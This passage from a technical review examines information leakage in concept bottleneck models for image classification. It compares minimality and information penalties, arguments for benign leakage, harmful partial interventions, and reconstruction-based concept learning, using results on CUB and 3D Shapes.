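A gentler approach keeps the decimals but penalises what they carry. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, point out that the usual concept loss only requires a value to contain its concept. A value that encoded the entire image could satisfy it. They add a second requirement, minimality, which means that the value contains nothing else:

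I(zⱼ; x | cⱼ) = 0

Here zⱼ is the value for concept j, x is the image and cⱼ is the label. The condition says that once someone knows the label, the image gives no further information about the value. Under their assumptions, the penalty that enforces it is proportional to a squared difference:

total loss = class loss + β × concept loss + γ × Σ (zⱼ − tⱼ)²

The target tⱼ is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. The probabilities 0.91 and 0.97 correspond to logits of 2.3 and 3.5, and the penalty pulls both towards 3. The model also adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each value, which blurs any remaining gap. Interventions become simpler too, because the user's "yes" corresponds to a fixed value of 3 rather than to a percentile of past predictions.

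To measure what the penalty removes, Almudévar and colleagues left some features out of the concept lists. They then estimated the share of uncertainty about those features that the concept values eliminated, beyond what the labels reveal.

| Model | 3D Shapes: hidden features | 3D Shapes: class accuracy | CUB: hidden features | CUB: class accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No concept loss | 45.5% | 100.0% | 3.8% | 77.4% |
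| Plain bottleneck | 18.1% | 100.0% | 3.8% | 77.6% |
| Concept embedding | 15.8% | 100.0% | 3.9% | 77.5% |
| Minimal, low γ | 2.5% | 100.0% | 3.4% | 78.3% |
| Minimal, medium γ | 0.2% | 32.2% | 2.8% | 77.4% |
| Minimal, high γ | 0.0% | 30.1% | 2.4% | 73.5% |

On 3D Shapes, the class is the object's shape, and the labelled concepts contain little information about it. Two models that convert their concepts to yes or no before predicting the class both scored 29.7%, so the plain bottleneck's 100% must have come from leakage. The low penalty removed nearly all the information about the hidden features, but accuracy stayed at 100%, so the concept values evidently still encoded the shape. A low score for hidden features therefore doesn't rule out complete leakage of the class. Only the stronger penalty settings removed the shape information too.

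On CUB, even the highest penalty lowered accuracy by only four points and concept accuracy by half a point. The differences in hidden information on this dataset are barely larger than the variation between runs. In most cases, the minimal models with low or medium penalties also responded best to interventions, whereas correcting many concepts could make the plain bottleneck worse.

Galliamov and colleagues penalise the total information between the image and the concept values, I(x; ĉ), including information about the concept itself. They rely on the concept and class losses to preserve the useful part. Unlike Almudévar and colleagues' method, the penalty came with higher accuracy in all the model families tested on CUB. For the soft joint model, accuracy rose from 70.8% to 72.7% and the Oracle Impurity Score fell from 4.7 to 2.0.

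Galliamov and colleagues' evidence for less leakage is weaker than it looks. The unpenalised hard joint model scored 4.3 on the same measure, close to the soft model's 4.7, which supports Parisini and colleagues' doubts about the measure. Galliamov and colleagues also found that plain bottleneck models sometimes kept less information about the image than the penalised versions. They suggest that plain models compress too much and lose useful features. If so, the benefit doesn't come simply from removing information, and the penalty may improve training in some other way.

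### The case for keeping some leakage

If the concept list is incomplete, a model without leakage can't use information the list leaves out. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that most real concept lists are incomplete, and that some leakage is often necessary for a model to be both accurate and correctable. On CUB with only 22 concepts, an independently trained bottleneck scored 47.6%. A hybrid model with 500 additional unlabelled units scored 73.3% and predicted the concepts about equally well.

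Leakage is benign, on this account, if it meets two conditions. Sufficiency means that the unlabelled part r contains what the image reveals about the class beyond the concepts:

I(y; r | c) ≈ I(y; x | c)

Localisation means that the information about each concept stays in the component that a correction replaces. To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a loss term that measures the class error when every concept is set to its true value. Large hybrids hardly responded to corrections until this term was added. With the term, an average of 4.3 of the five largest weights for each species matched those of the independently trained model, compared with 4.5 between two independently trained models.

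This overlap shows that the hybrid relies on the named concepts in a similar way, but not how much the other 500 units contribute together. The hybrid's 26-point advantage suggests that they contribute a lot, and an explanation that lists only the concepts leaves their contribution out. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that the bottleneck's explanation is also partial if its concept list is incomplete, and that the bottleneck is much less accurate. That is a fair argument for users who mainly want accuracy and the option to correct the model, but it is less convincing for an auditor who has to know what a decision rested on.

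*Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026), which Espinosa Zarlenga co-authored, proves that the corrections can do arbitrarily great harm even if localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds arbitrarily closely. For example, unlabelled units might have learned to compensate for a typical mistake in "red wing". If a user fixes the mistake, the units still compensate for it, and the model's answer becomes wrong. Espinosa Zarlenga had already conceded that the two conditions don't guarantee useful corrections, because a correction's effect also depends on the class predictor.

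In practice, users correct a few concepts, but the added loss term covers only the case in which they correct all of them. Verghese and colleagues trained hybrids on 80 different sets of 50 CUB attributes and simulated 512 orders of correction. With the added term, correcting every concept helped slightly on average, but in 91.2% of the orders the average class loss was at some point higher than with no correction.

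They therefore penalise any increase in loss when one more concept gets its true value:

L_mono = average of max(0, loss after the next correction − loss before it)

The new penalty lowered the share of orders with a harmful stage to 51.4% and reduced the greatest harm by 93%, with almost no change in accuracy. Even without the penalty, both the harm and the benefit were small. Correcting all 50 concepts in that case reduced the average loss by only 0.0019, which suggests that the concepts had little influence on these models' answers.

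### Learned concepts have no label to exceed

All the measures of leakage subtract what the true concept label would reveal. SENN's concepts and FLINT's attributes have no true labels, so these measures can't be applied to them. Class information in them isn't excess either, because they are trained to explain the class or the predictor's output. Too much of it shows up as a different fault, where an attribute copies a class. FLINT discourages this with its entropy terms.

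Leakage becomes meaningful again once someone names the concept. Parekh and colleagues call one attribute "red-headed birds", and people could check this name by labelling photographs for red heads and computing the leakage scores of Parisini and colleagues. An attribute could fail this test because it leaks or because its name is wrong, and nobody can tell which without a label fixed in advance. The value of FLINT's "blotchy texture" attribute also gave the decoder information about where a cat's head was, so the attribute could be a leaky texture concept or an accurate concept with a poor name.

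Reconstruction makes such mixtures likely. Because a network computes the concept values z from the image x alone, the information they hold about the image splits into two parts:

I(z; x) = I(z; c) + I(z; x | c)

The information in the concept values has two parts. The first is information about the labelled concepts c, which can't exceed H(c), the information in the labels. The second is everything else. Minimality pushes the second part towards zero, while a reconstruction loss rewards a larger total. Once the values contain all the information about the concepts, only the second part can grow.

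With CUB's voted labels, the conflict between minimal concept values and image reconstruction is extreme. Every bird of a species has the same 112 labels, so there are at most 200 different lists of labels, and H(c) is at most log₂ 200, or about 7.6 bits. A decoder given perfectly minimal concept values could draw at most 200 pictures, one for each species, with the same pose and background every time. To reconstruct the actual photograph, it needs values that also vary with the pose, the light and the branch, but Almudévar and colleagues' penalty removes that variation.

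There was a reason to accept leakage in FLINT, since most attributes showed no consistent pattern without the decoder. When a model has no concept labels, reconstruction is one of the few constraints that tie a concept to the image at all. In a bottleneck model, the labels provide that tie, so the concept values can be restricted to information about the concept.

A model can reduce the conflict by giving the decoder another source of information. VisCoIN does this with a second, unconstrained list of numbers, so the concepts need not carry pose and background. GlanceNets use an autoencoder to separate the factors that make up an image and match only some of them to labelled concepts. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) describes them among the remedies for leakage. Almudévar and colleagues propose an extra variable for information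 that is needed to predict the class but missing from the concepts. If the class predictor uses this variable, the variable is a side channel and can undermine interventions. If only the decoder uses it, it does not interfere with interventions, but reconstruction constrains the concepts less as the variable supplies more of the image.
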